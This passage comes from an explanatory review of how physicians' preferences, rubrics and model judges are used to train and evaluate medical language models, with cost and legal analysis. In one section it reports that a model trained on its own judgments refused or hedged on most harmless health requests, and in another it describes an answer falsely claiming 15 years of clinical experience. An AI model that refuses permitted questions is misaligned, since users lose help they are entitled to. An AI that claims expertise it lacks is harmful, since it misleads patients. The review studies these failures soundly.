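The cost estimate assumes 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per note, at May 2024 prices. LLaMA-Clinic cost $0.20 per million tokens, or $0.0008 per note, 3.75 times cheaper than Gemini 1.0 Pro in the later version. By the same calculation, the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 would have cost $0.0036 per note, more than Gemini. LLaMA-Clinic was cheap because it was small, and its open weights reduced the cost only by letting the team train a small model to do the job.

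The price also comes from Fireworks.ai, an outside company that hosts models, so it applies when records leave the hospital, which local models are supposed to prevent. A hospital with its own servers would pay for the hardware, spare capacity for busy times, and maintenance staff. Even if the estimate held, the saving would be $2,200 on a million notes. At $100 an hour, that would pay for 22 hours of a physician's time, but in each round the internists had to read six versions of the note for each of 147 visits.

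### Heart-failure nursing notes

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, used DPO with far more pairs but much less direct expert judgment. They trained Mistral-7B to rewrite informal intensive care nursing notes in a clear, standard form, using 8,838 notes on patients with heart failure from MIMIC-III, a de-identified American database.

The 21,210 preference pairs came from three sets of 7,070 texts: rewrites by GPT that experts had verified, rewrites by Mistral, and the original notes. The researchers ranked the sets in that order, from best to worst. They probably paired every two versions of each note, since that gives three pairs per note and 21,210 in total. If so, a third of the pairs taught the model to prefer Mistral's rewrite to the nurse's original. But the untrained Mistral sometimes invented events, such as a planned MRI scan, and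 a fixed ranking would place such a rewrite above the accurate note it came from.

It is also unclear how much the experts did, though no nurse chose between two versions of a note. The paper's summary describes the GPT texts as expert-verified, but its limitations section describes the pairs as synthetic and "without human expert validation". Perhaps experts checked the GPT texts but not the ranking.

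Clinical experts rated 100 notes from each source on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Mistral, untrained | Mistral, DPO | GPT with experts | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2 | 79.6 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Completeness | 62.8 | 77.3 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
| Logical consistency | 67.4 | 81.5 | 95.3 | 98.3 |
| Readability | 76.1 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
| Structural clarity | 83.7 | 89.7 | 95.9 | 98.5 |

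DPO brought a significant gain on every measure except structural clarity. The model's score on BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference text, also rose from 0.173 to 0.318. But the references were GPT's rewrites, which the model had been trained to imitate, so the BLEU comparison has the same weakness as Savage's test of summaries.

The paper's example is less encouraging than the averages. The original note records that staff had lowered a patient's PEEP (the pressure a ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths) to 7.5, the oxygen to 50%, and the inspiratory pressure (which pushes air in) to 22. The DPO model's output said that the inspiratory pressure had gone from 12 to 7.5 and the oxygen from 60% to 50%. It mislabelled the PEEP as inspiratory pressure, left out the 22, and included two made-up starting values. The untrained Mistral also mislabelled the pressures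 but did not make up starting values.

The only local model the study tested with prompting alone was Mistral without the study's training. Its prompt probably resembled the training instructions, which required full words instead of non-medical abbreviations, a proper structure, and clinical accuracy. Fan and colleagues didn't try worked examples, a rule against adding values, or a second call to check each number against the original. DPO therefore improved Mistral over a basic prompt, but the study doesn't show how much a better prompt would have helped. GPT's far higher scores don't show this either, because they include the experts' corrections.

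Both projects also depended on an outside model to write the preferred answers. They could use Gemini and GPT because the dialogues were invented and the nursing notes were de-identified. A hospital that can't send its own records out would need clinicians, or a larger open-weight model on its own machines, to write the answers.

### Small models that write their own prompts

Chuang and colleagues avoided this problem in their dental study by never giving the notes to an outside model. The small models generated their own prompts, and the preferred answers came from the dentists' annotations.

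For each of the 19 kinds of information, a model used annotated sentences to write an instruction. It checked the instruction against a list of criteria, such as clear rules on what to leave out, and revised it if necessary. It then tested the instruction on validation sentences and, if F1 stayed below 0.8, tried again, for up to five rounds. The model wrote 20 instructions for each kind and kept up to three. In use, a vote among these instructions decided whether a sentence mentioned that kind of information, and the model pooled what they extracted.

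The researchers varied what the models could draw on when writing their prompts. The scores are F1 on the 1,000 test notes.

| Material for writing the prompt | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 0.701 | 0.656 | 0.609 |
| Short descriptions | 0.723 | 0.691 | 0.611 |
| Examples and descriptions | 0.744 | 0.740 | 0.601 |
| Both, with feedback on errors | 0.780 | 0.723 | 0.620 |

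Richer prompts raised the best model's score by 0.079, and SFT followed by DPO raised it by another 0.084, to 0.864. Llama gained almost nothing from richer prompts and 0.186 from training. The models had already tested and refined even the prompts in the first row, and the study did not include an ordinary handwritten prompt for comparison, so the full benefit of prompt optimization could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

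The descriptions provided expert knowledge with little effort, since people wrote one for each kind of information, usually in a sentence or two. The one for medication allergies, for example, includes an instruction to ignore phrases such as "no allergy to penicillin". Adding descriptions to the examples raised the smaller Qwen's score by 0.084, as much as training later added for the larger one.

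The models still used the same prompts after DPO. Qwen2.5-14B took about 21 hours to process 1,000 notes on one high-end graphics processor both before and after DPO, or more than a minute per note. Some serious gaps also remained despite high average scores. After DPO, every allergy that Qwen2.5-14B extracted was correct, but it found only 69% of those in the notes, so a dentist couldn't rely on it to check for allergies.

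The self-written prompts were also useful for choosing a model. A model's F1 on its own trial sentences predicted its rank on the test notes better than its score on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, did (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.64, respectively). Chuang and colleagues call this signal "label-free", though the trial sentences came from notes that dentists had labelled. A hospital could have several models write prompts over a few days, then train only the most promising models. If DPO ruined a model, as it did with Gemma, the hospital would still have the prompts.

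### Legal duties after changing the weights

Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that fine-tunes a model is very unlikely to take on the legal duties of the company that made it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

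None of these projects came close to that limit. Meta trained LLaMA-2 on two trillion tokens. The version of LLaMA-Clinic that the physicians rated had continued pretraining on 0.2 billion, one ten-thousandth as many, and the later stages used far less data. Mistral-7B's maker hasn't published the amount of computation used to train it. For such cases, the law firm Freshfields describes a fallback limit of a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The European Commission uses 10^23 as its threshold for calling a language model general-purpose. Fan and colleagues trained for at most two hours on one processor that can perform about 3 × 10^14 operations a second. That comes to at most about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one fifteen-thousandth of the fallback limit.

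Even if the organisation exceeded the limit, it would be responsible only for its modification, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by Orrick, another law firm. Prompting can't exceed the limit because it involves no training.

These rules cover the makers of models, whereas the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems depend more on what a system is for. As adopted in 2024, Article 25 makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, so a hospital that prompted a general chatbot to do it could take on a provider's duties without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning a model to tidy up notes might not have that effect.

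In the United States, privacy law doesn't require a hospital to keep its records on site. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows a hospital to share them with an outside provider under a contract called a business associate agreement. Fan and colleagues list this agreement as a requirement for GPT-4 but not for a locally run Mistral. Fine-tuning creates its own privacy risk because a model can memorize passages from its training data and repeat them later. A hospital that trains on real notes should therefore protect the new weights as carefully as the notes.

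US medical device law, like the EU's, starts from the software's intended use. If a tool counts as a device and reached the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, its manufacturer must file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule has no exception for prompts, so rewriting one could require a new submission, just as retraining the model could.

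## What therapists' and physicians' judgments cost, and how often they disagree

Collecting physicians' choices was the slowest stage of training LLaMA-Clinic. A developer can save most of that time by asking clinicians to describe a good answer, then using a language model to judge answers. Researchers used this method to build PsychoCounsel-Preference, a set of about 36,000 preference pairs for counselling. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and two therapists checked 200 of them.

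### PsychoCounsel's seven principles

For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with professors of social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for a therapist's reply. Four basic principles cover empathy, relevance to the client's situation, clarity, and avoiding harm. The other three come from client-centred counselling. The reply should help clients explore their own thoughts, support their control over their decisions, and suit their readiness to change.

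The researchers collected 26,483 client messages from public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 20, replied to each message as a therapist. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two replies became a preference pair only if their averages differed by at least one point. This produced 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

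To check the labels, the researchers hired two freelance psychotherapists through Upwork. The two agreed on 174 of the 200 pairs (87%). One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, so GPT-4o matched them about as well as they matched each other. But the one-point rule had already removed pairs of similar quality, so therapists would probably agree less often about two good replies.

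The researchers used the pairs to train Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary DPO and with a repeated version, in which the model wrote eight new replies to each message and a reward model picked the best and worst for the next round. GPT-4o then compared its own replies with the trained model's.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Preferred to GPT-4o, any length | Preferred to GPT-4o, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3% | 18.5% |
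| DPO | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO | 87.0% | 77.0% |

These scores partly reflect how well the model had learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. The therapists' verdicts on another 200 pairs are better evidence. They matched GPT-4o's verdicts in 82.5% of cases and favored the trained model on nearly every principle. When the replies were of similar length, the therapists preferred the trained model on safety in 81% of cases and on self-exploration in 94%. Without a length limit, they found GPT-4o clearer in 80% of cases, because the trained model wrote longer replies.

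None of this shows that training works better than a good prompt. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a therapist, but they don't describe giving it the seven principles, which would fit in a half-page prompt.

The principles may also leave out something important. In one of the paper's examples, a client fears that relatives want to kill them and suspects "something more" than anxiety. The trained model's reply is warmer and more detailed than GPT-4o's. Both replies include questions about the other symptoms, but neither recommends a psychiatric assessment. Zhang and colleagues say that a therapist should review the model's replies before a client sees them.

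### ProMedical's ten physicians

In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also left most of the labelling to models but had physicians annotate the whole test set. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each of about 50,000 medical questions. Medical professionals corrected the rubrics in batches of 500, and the corrected ones went into Gemini's prompt as examples for later batches. GPT-4.1 then marked answers against the rubrics and agreed with the experts' marks 93.2% of the time.

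One correction shows what the physicians contributed. A user asking about an aunt with liver cancer had written "If you are a doctor, please answer." Gemini's rubric disqualified a careful, sympathetic answer because the model had said it was an AI. An expert objected that such a disclaimer is a safety requirement, and the revised rubric calls for a professional tone rather than a claim to be a doctor. The corrected rubric could influence every rubric Gemini wrote afterwards. ClinAlign, another project, also turns physicians' preferences into reusable principles.

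Each rubric has core criteria, bonus criteria and safety violations. The answer with fewer safety violations wins. Core criteria break ties, and bonus criteria break any that remain. In one example, a very empathetic answer about a prenatal test lost because it included a claim to have more than 15 years of experience reading such reports.

Ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice, annotated ProMedical's 795 test items. Each item consisted of a question, two answers and a rubric, and took about 30 minutes to annotate. The physicians worked independently, and when two disagreed, a third, senior physician decided. They received $4 per item, or about $8 an hour, which Geng and colleagues describe as well above the usual rate for text annotation. The PsychoCounsel therapists received $1,500 each, or about $60 an hour. If two physicians assessed every ProMedical item,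 their work took about 795 hours and cost $6,360, excluding the senior physician's decisions. At the therapists' rate, it would have cost about $47,700.

The researchers trained a reward model with eight billion weights on the labelled data. On the physicians' test set, it picked the better answer 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for GPT-5. They then used this reward model to train Qwen3-8B. GRPO gave an overall score of 76.4%, PPO 74.2% and DPO 72.1%. However, the paper reports the same three component scores, to two decimal places, for the GRPO-trained model and the reward model. One set is probably a copying error, so GRPO's lead over DPO is uncertain.

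### What 5,000 preference pairs would cost

Two projects, which paid $8 and $60 an hour, are too few to establish a market rate. The budget below assumes $150 an hour for physicians, three judges for each of 5,000 pairs, and four minutes per judgment. Four minutes is roughly what the PsychoCounsel payments imply. At $60 an hour, $1,500 pays for 25 hours. If each therapist judged all 400 pairs in that time, each pair took at most 3.75 minutes on average.

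5,000 pairs × 3 judges × 4 minutes = 1,000 hours, or $150,000.

One possible return on this money is a shorter prompt. Suppose that training lets the developer remove 6,000 tokens of instructions and examples from every call, and that the provider charges $2 per million input tokens. The saving is

6,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.012 per call,

and the labels pay for themselves after $150,000 / $0.012 = 12.5 million calls. A service that handles 10,000 questions a day would need 3.4 years to get there.

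Many providers charge less for the part of a prompt that stays the same from call to call, because they can store (cache) the results of processing it. In the table, cached tokens are assumed to cost a tenth of the normal price, and one or two assumptions change at a time.

| Assumptions | Cost of labels | Saving per call | Calls to break even | Time at 10,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $150,000 | $0.012 | 12.5 million | 3.4 years |
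| $60 an hour | $60,000 | $0.012 | 5 million | 1.4 years |
| One judge per pair | $50,000 | $0.012 | 4.2 million | 1.1 years |
| 30 minutes per judgment | $1,125,000 | $0.012 | 93.8 million | 26 years |
| Cached prompt | $150,000 | $0.0012 | 125 million | 34 years |
| Cached prompt, one judge per pair | $50,000 | $0.0012 | 41.7 million | 11 years |

Caching matters most here because a long prompt stays the same from call to call. A 6,000-token prompt is also longer than the average in *AGENTIF*, which is 2,300 tokens. At that length, even without caching, it would take about 33 million calls for the prompt to cost as much as the labels.

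A model upgrade can end the savings early. A developer that handles 10,000 calls a day and moves to a new base model after a year will have saved $43,800, less than a third of the cost of the labels. The team can reuse the pairs, but their rejected answers show the old model's mistakes. The new model may also need fewer instructions in the first place.

The calculation leaves out training, hosting and testing, which would raise the break-even point, and the hours experts would spend on a good prompt, which would lower it. Still, a single clinic or hospital is unlikely to recover the cost of physicians' preferences through shorter prompts, so better answers would have to justify the expense.

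### How often clinicians agree

Paying for three judges makes sense only if a single judge is unreliable. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the largest set of such judgments, which comes from OpenAI's test of health conversations. HealthBench uses criteria written by physicians. For part of it, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on whether an answer met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

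Much of the agreement in the other 77.5% could be chance. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who ticked "met" at that rate without reading anything would agree in about 65% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the physicians, it is just under 0.4. The PsychoCounsel therapists chose between two replies, so chance agreement would be about 50%, and their 87% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.74. Geng and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.88 for the ProMedical physicians, who checked answers against detailed rubrics.

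(HealthBench's makers reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians. They must have calculated it differently, since the physicians were unanimous in more than 75% of cases.)

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the variation in the judgments. Differences between physicians, such as one being stricter than another, explained 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the case or on how a particular physician responded to it. Replacing strict or lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

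Missing information was one of the few identifiable causes of disagreement between physicians. If a patient asks whether it is safe to double a dose but doesn't name the drug, one physician may accept a cautious general answer while another insists that the model should have asked which drug. When a question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as for clear questions. The odds did not change when the medicine itself was uncertain. Developers can add the missing details before asking for labels, but this would probably reduce disagreement only slightly, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

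Physicians disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). The disagreement about emergencies is worrying if these labels are used to train a model, since a wrong decision there can do the most harm. It's also hard to predict which cases need a second opinion. A program that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion distinguished cases where physicians disagreed from unanimous ones only slightly better than guessing (an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance).

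More detailed scales produce more disagreement. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, asked 15 clinicians to grade 250 items, including answers to patients' questions, letters between doctors, and health images and videos. The rubric covers ten areas, such as accuracy, safety and empathy, each rated on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Two clinicians gave exactly the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on which of the four kinds of task they were grading. When the researchers combined the two positive ratings and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%.

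If raters chose among the four points at random, with equal probability, they would give the same score 25% of the time, so the lowest result is not much better than chance. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. Clinicians may therefore agree fairly well on whether an answer is acceptable but still disagree on how good it is. The assessors were members of the research team, and some attended a meeting to practise with the tool. Freelance annotators using it for the first time might agree less.

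All of these figures come from written rules or scales. The physicians in Savage's study agreed far more often, but they had an answer key. Preference labels are most useful when there is no answer key, which is also when clinicians are most likely to disagree.

### What a split vote does to DPO

Suppose three physicians compare answers A and B to the question about white cells in urine, and two prefer A. Most datasets would record "A is better", the same label as for a unanimous vote. To see what this discards, let q be the share of votes for A, and let m be the scaled margin from the DPO loss, which is positive when training has favoured A. The loss that takes account of all the votes is

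q × (−log σ(m)) + (1 − q) × (−log σ(−m)).

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = q, where m is the margin and q is the share of physicians who preferred answer A. If they vote 2 to 1 for A, q is 0.667 and the best margin is log(0.667 / 0.333) = 0.69, so training stops widening the margin there. If the label records only the majority's choice, "A is better", q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The first update is also three times as strong, with a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.167. The majority label therefore makes the model more confident than the physicians were.

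Wrong labels do further damage when the model already prefers the better answer, because DPO treats the model's ranking as wrong and gives the pair a larger update.

Majority votes reduce the number of wrong labels. If each physician independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of three gives the right label for 89.6% of pairs, and a majority of five for 94.2%. Three judges would split on 48% of pairs. But the HealthBench results suggest that physicians' errors aren't independent, since they depend so much on the case. On a truly borderline pair, five judges may be no more informative than one.

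Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, go further and assume that the vote share itself may be wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, replaces q in the loss with

q + √(ρ q(1 − q)) if the model currently prefers B, or q − √(ρ q(1 − q)) if it prefers A,

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The number ρ sets how much error to allow for. With q = 0.667 and ρ = 0.1, the square root is 0.149. If the model prefers B, DPO-PRO uses 0.816 and pushes it towards A more firmly than the votes alone would. Once the model prefers A, it uses 0.518, and the best margin is only 0.07. A vote of 2 to 1 can thus correct a model that leans towards B but can't make it strongly prefer A.

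When q is 0 or 1, the square root is zero and DPO-PRO changes nothing. This is a weakness with a small panel, because the method treats a 3–0 vote as certain. A developer could first move the vote shares toward one half, for example by adding one imaginary vote to each side, which turns 3–0 into 0.8 and 2–1 into 0.6.

### DPO-PRO on a simulated maternal-health programme

The researchers tested DPO-PRO with data from ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit that sends mothers automated health messages by phone. In their simulation, health workers could call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. A manager writes an instruction, such as "focus on young mothers with low incomes," and a small language model turns it into a formula that scores possible outcomes. A planning program then uses the formula to choose whom to call.

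Each preference pair compared two such formulas. GPT-4o-mini, not a health worker, compared the results of each pair ten times, and q was the share of its votes for one formula. The researchers made 9,500 pairs from 190 instructions, and in a second experiment they flipped each preference with a probability of 30%. They scored the resulting call plans with human-designed formulas and also had GPT-4o-mini compare each plan with a reference plan.

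| Method | Score, original labels | Score, 30% flipped | Wins, original labels | Wins, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5,465 | 5,707 | 15.4% | 13.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 5,678 | 5,808 | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.3 | 5,797 | 5,905 | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.0 | 6,073 | – | 24.8% | – |

With the original labels, DPO-PRO scored up to 6% higher than DPO. Flipping almost a third of the preferences should have lowered DPO's score, but it raised the score by 4%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already noisy and that the extra noise kept the model from fitting them too closely. The 4% gain could also be partly luck.

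In a separate test on general questions, DPO-PRO did slightly worse than DPO on GPT-4o-mini's comparisons when the labels were clean or 30% were flipped. It did better only when 60% were flipped. Clinicians' labels are unlikely to be wrong that often, so the case for using DPO-PRO on them is still weak. Keeping the vote shares instead of the majority label is simpler and requires no choice of ρ.

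Gemini 2.0 produced the best results without additional training. It wrote a formula and revised it based on simulated results. This process took longer as the number of mothers grew, while the fine-tuned model's time stayed constant. Using Gemini also required an outside provider. These may be good reasons for a programme with sensitive records to accept the fine-tuned model's lower score.

### Safety training with models as judges

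A model judge costs little and doesn't get tired, and on HealthBench GPT-4.1's judgments matched physicians' about as often as physicians' matched each other's. But it still isn't interchangeable with a panel of physicians. When several physicians vote, their individual errors partly cancel out, whereas a model that is too lenient makes the same mistake on every pair, and a model trained on its judgments learns that mistake.

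In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained a model over several rounds. They used CARES, a set of more than 18,000 artificial health requests, ranging from harmless questions to requests for help falsifying patient records. In each round, the model answered the training requests, and a judge classified every answer as accepting, cautious or refusing. The researchers trained the model first with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and then with DPO. They used the version with the better combined score for safety and helpfulness in the next round.

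No clinician judged the answers. The model judged itself in some experiments, and Llama 3.2 3B judged it in others, either as released or fine-tuned to imitate GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also scored every version as a reference. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 200 answers and found a Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.81.

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores for the version that advanced in each round. The first number is F1 for recognizing harmful requests, and the second is the share of harmless requests that the model refused or answered with caution.

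| Model | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Itself | 0.86 / 19% | 0.75 / 11% | 0.75 / 7% | 0.84 / 12% | 0.91 / 22% |
| Llama 8B | Itself | 0.85 / 19% | 0.86 / 19% | 0.87 / 17% | 0.87 / 25% | 0.86 / 28% |
| Meditron 8B | Itself | 0.89 / 81% | 0.90 / 78% | 0.91 / 55% | 0.91 / 57% | 0.91 / 53% |
| Meditron 8B | Llama 3B | 0.83 / 18% | 0.84 / 19% | 0.85 / 20% | 0.85 / 21% | 0.85 / 21% |
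| Meditron 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3B | 0.89 / 32% | 0.91 / 33% | 0.90 / 32% | 0.91 / 43% | 0.90 / 46% |
| Mistral 7B | Itself | 0.87 / 17% | 0.88 / 14% | 0.86 / 17% | 0.87 / 22% | 0.87 / 18% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3B | 0.84 / 10% | 0.86 / 15% | 0.87 / 24% | 0.88 / 31% | 0.88 / 23% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuned Llama 3B | 0.88 / 23% | 0.90 / 45% | 0.91 / 39% | 0.91 / 33% | 0.91 / 33% |

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look because about 78% of the requests in CARES are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.88. Meditron, a medical version of Llama, came close to that after one round of judging itself. Before training, it had an F1 of 0.82 on the test set and was needlessly cautious with 17% of harmless requests. After the round, it scored 0.89 on the validation set and refused or hedged on 81% of harmless requests.

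The judges often missed such changes. By round 5, Mistral's rate of needless refusals was 0% by its own judgments but 18% by GPT-4o-mini's. Llama 8B instead overcounted its needless refusals, at 74% compared with 28% by GPT-4o-mini's count. Fine-tuning the outside judge to imitate GPT-4o-mini didn't solve the problem. In the last round, the fine-tuned judge put Mistral's rate at 12%, while GPT-4o-mini put it at 33%. Llama 3B without fine-tuning kept Meditron's needless refusals near 20%, but also left it with the lowest F1 in the last round.

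Nghiem and colleagues conclude that people still have to monitor the process. A small panel could do this for far less than it costs to label the training data. If one physician read the model's answers to 200 harmless requests after each of five training rounds, at four minutes per answer, the work would take 67 hours and cost $10,000 at $150 an hour. With 200 answers, an estimated refusal rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect Meditron's jump to 81% after the first round, before the developer runs the other four.

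## Turning physicians' preferences into reusable principles: ClinAlign

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned physicians' judgments on 7,034 pairs of answers into 119 written principles. Training with these principles raised the score of a model with 30 billion weights from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations. The principles also helped models without this training revise their own answers. But the researchers report exact scores only for the training, so it is unclear how much training added beyond prompting with the same expert knowledge.

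### Why developers moved from preferences to criteria

The better of two answers can still be dangerous. If both replies to the patient with white cells in the urine recommended last year's antibiotics, a physician asked to choose would have to pick one. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* reports that some models clinicians often preferred still had substantial rates of harmful or inaccurate answers, and that these failures varied by specialty.

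Raters using a rubric check each item separately, such as whether the reply warns against taking the leftover antibiotics, so their personal taste has less influence. Metwally and McDuff (2025) report in *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* that Google's more precise rubrics saved time and made raters agree more often than existing methods did.

Rubrics are also more useful than preference labels in reinforcement learning. A label covers only the two answers the clinician read, while a rubric can score any answer to the same question, including those the model writes later in training.

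Preferences are still useful as a final check. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes evaluations based on physicians' rubrics, but also a panel of physicians who judged the model's answers against those of other physicians.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics, which have a median of 11 criteria. The conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, points out that language models generated most of the HealthBench conversations.

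Every criterion has positive or negative points. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman who is about to start insulin and fears needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for telling her how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and 4 for referring her to her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for invented information and 2 for being too technical. The score is

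points earned / total of the positive points.

An answer that meets the four positive criteria and avoids both penalties scores 22/22, or 100%. If it ignored the needles and included an invented fact, it would score (5 + 7 + 4 − 8) / 22, or 36%. In OpenAI's version, GPT-4.1 grades each criterion separately. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians did not clearly justify the weights or formally link them to medical evidence. In the insulin example, nothing explains why needles are worth 6 points and advice about doses only 4.

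HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 of the more difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria on which physicians agreed strongly. HealthBench Professional, a newer test, covers clinicians' own uses of a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5, adjusted for length | GPT-6 Astra, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
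| HealthBench | 58.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.8 | 34.2 | 31.5 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.7 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 57.2 | 68.2 | 51.8 | 64.7 |

The adjustment takes points from answers longer than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones. Without it, Astra scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Professional but only 0.4 higher on Hard. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the strongest models and recommends Professional for measuring further progress.

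### From corrected rubrics to general principles

Lyu and colleagues, of Ant Group and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, first tried SFT on HealthBench itself. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each of 3,000 questions, with the rubric in its prompt, and they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reproduce these answers. The Qwen3 model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the other 2,000 showed no lasting gain. They conclude that the model had memorized the rubrics without learning to apply them more widely. They tried only one small model and one set of training settings, so SFT might still work with other data.

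They then built their own rubrics and principles in six steps:

1. GPT-5.1 searched 103,575 questions from public collections of chatbot conversations and picked out 7,034 medical ones. Each came with two answers.
2. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided.
3. GPT-5.1 read the question, the answers and the physicians' choice, then drafted 7 to 20 criteria.
4. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the result. If they disagreed, they went through another round. They accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and the rest by the third.
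5. GPT-5.1 sorted the rubrics by type of situation, and a program grouped similar criteria. GPT-5.1 summarized each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 principles.
6. For 16,872 new questions, GPT-5.1 identified the situation, retrieved the matching principles (22.9 on average) and turned them into criteria for that question.

All three physicians made the same choice for 55.2% of the pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. They agreed with the original users' choices 60% to 64% of the time. Physicians therefore differed from lay users only somewhat more than they differed from each other.

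The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours. At $24 an hour, it cost $15,173, or $2.16 per example. At the $150 an hour assumed in the earlier budget for preference pairs, it would have cost about $95,000. The physicians also worked very fast. If the 632 hours include the choices in step 2, each choice or review took about a minute on average, compared with 30 minutes per item for ProMedical's physicians. Some reviewers may have approved GPT-5.1's drafts without reading them carefully, which would also help explain why three quarters passed in the first round.

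The principles cover four aspects of a situation: how urgent it is, what information is missing, whether the user is a professional, and what the user wants done. There are 21 types of request, from interpreting tests to insurance paperwork. GPT-5.1 proposed most of these types from the data, but physicians noticed that it had underrepresented advice before and after surgery, so they added a type for that.

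In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) also developed general rubrics for training and evaluation. They report that this greatly reduced the cost of writing rubrics without lowering performance.

### The urine question, from principles to score

The two replies from the start of this reference illustrate the last step. Answer A asks about symptoms and tells the patient to wait, while answer B recommends the old antibiotics. The table's guidance paraphrases ClinAlign's principles and definitions, but the criteria are illustrative examples.

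| Situation | ClinAlign's guidance | Criterion for this question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly urgent | Say when and where to seek care | Lists symptoms that need prompt care, such as fever with back pain | No | No |
| Missing details that the patient can supply | Ask targeted questions | Asks about burning, urgency and fever | Yes | No |
| Layperson | Use plain language and give clear actions | Gives a next step in plain words | Yes | Yes |
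| Test result | Avoid firm conclusions from a single value | Explains that white cells alone don't prove an infection | Yes | No |
| Medication | Avoid directing the patient to a drug or dose | Advises against taking the old antibiotics without a clinician's approval | Yes | No |

If each criterion counts equally, A scores 4/5, or 0.8, and B scores 0.2. ClinAlign trains with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question. The model writes eight answers for each question, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks them against the criteria. If the eight scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, A is 1.5 standard deviations above the average and B is 1.5 below, so training makes A more likely and B less likely.

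The run-time method does not change the model's weights. The model receives its draft and the criteria, finds that A lacks a warning about urgent symptoms, and adds one.

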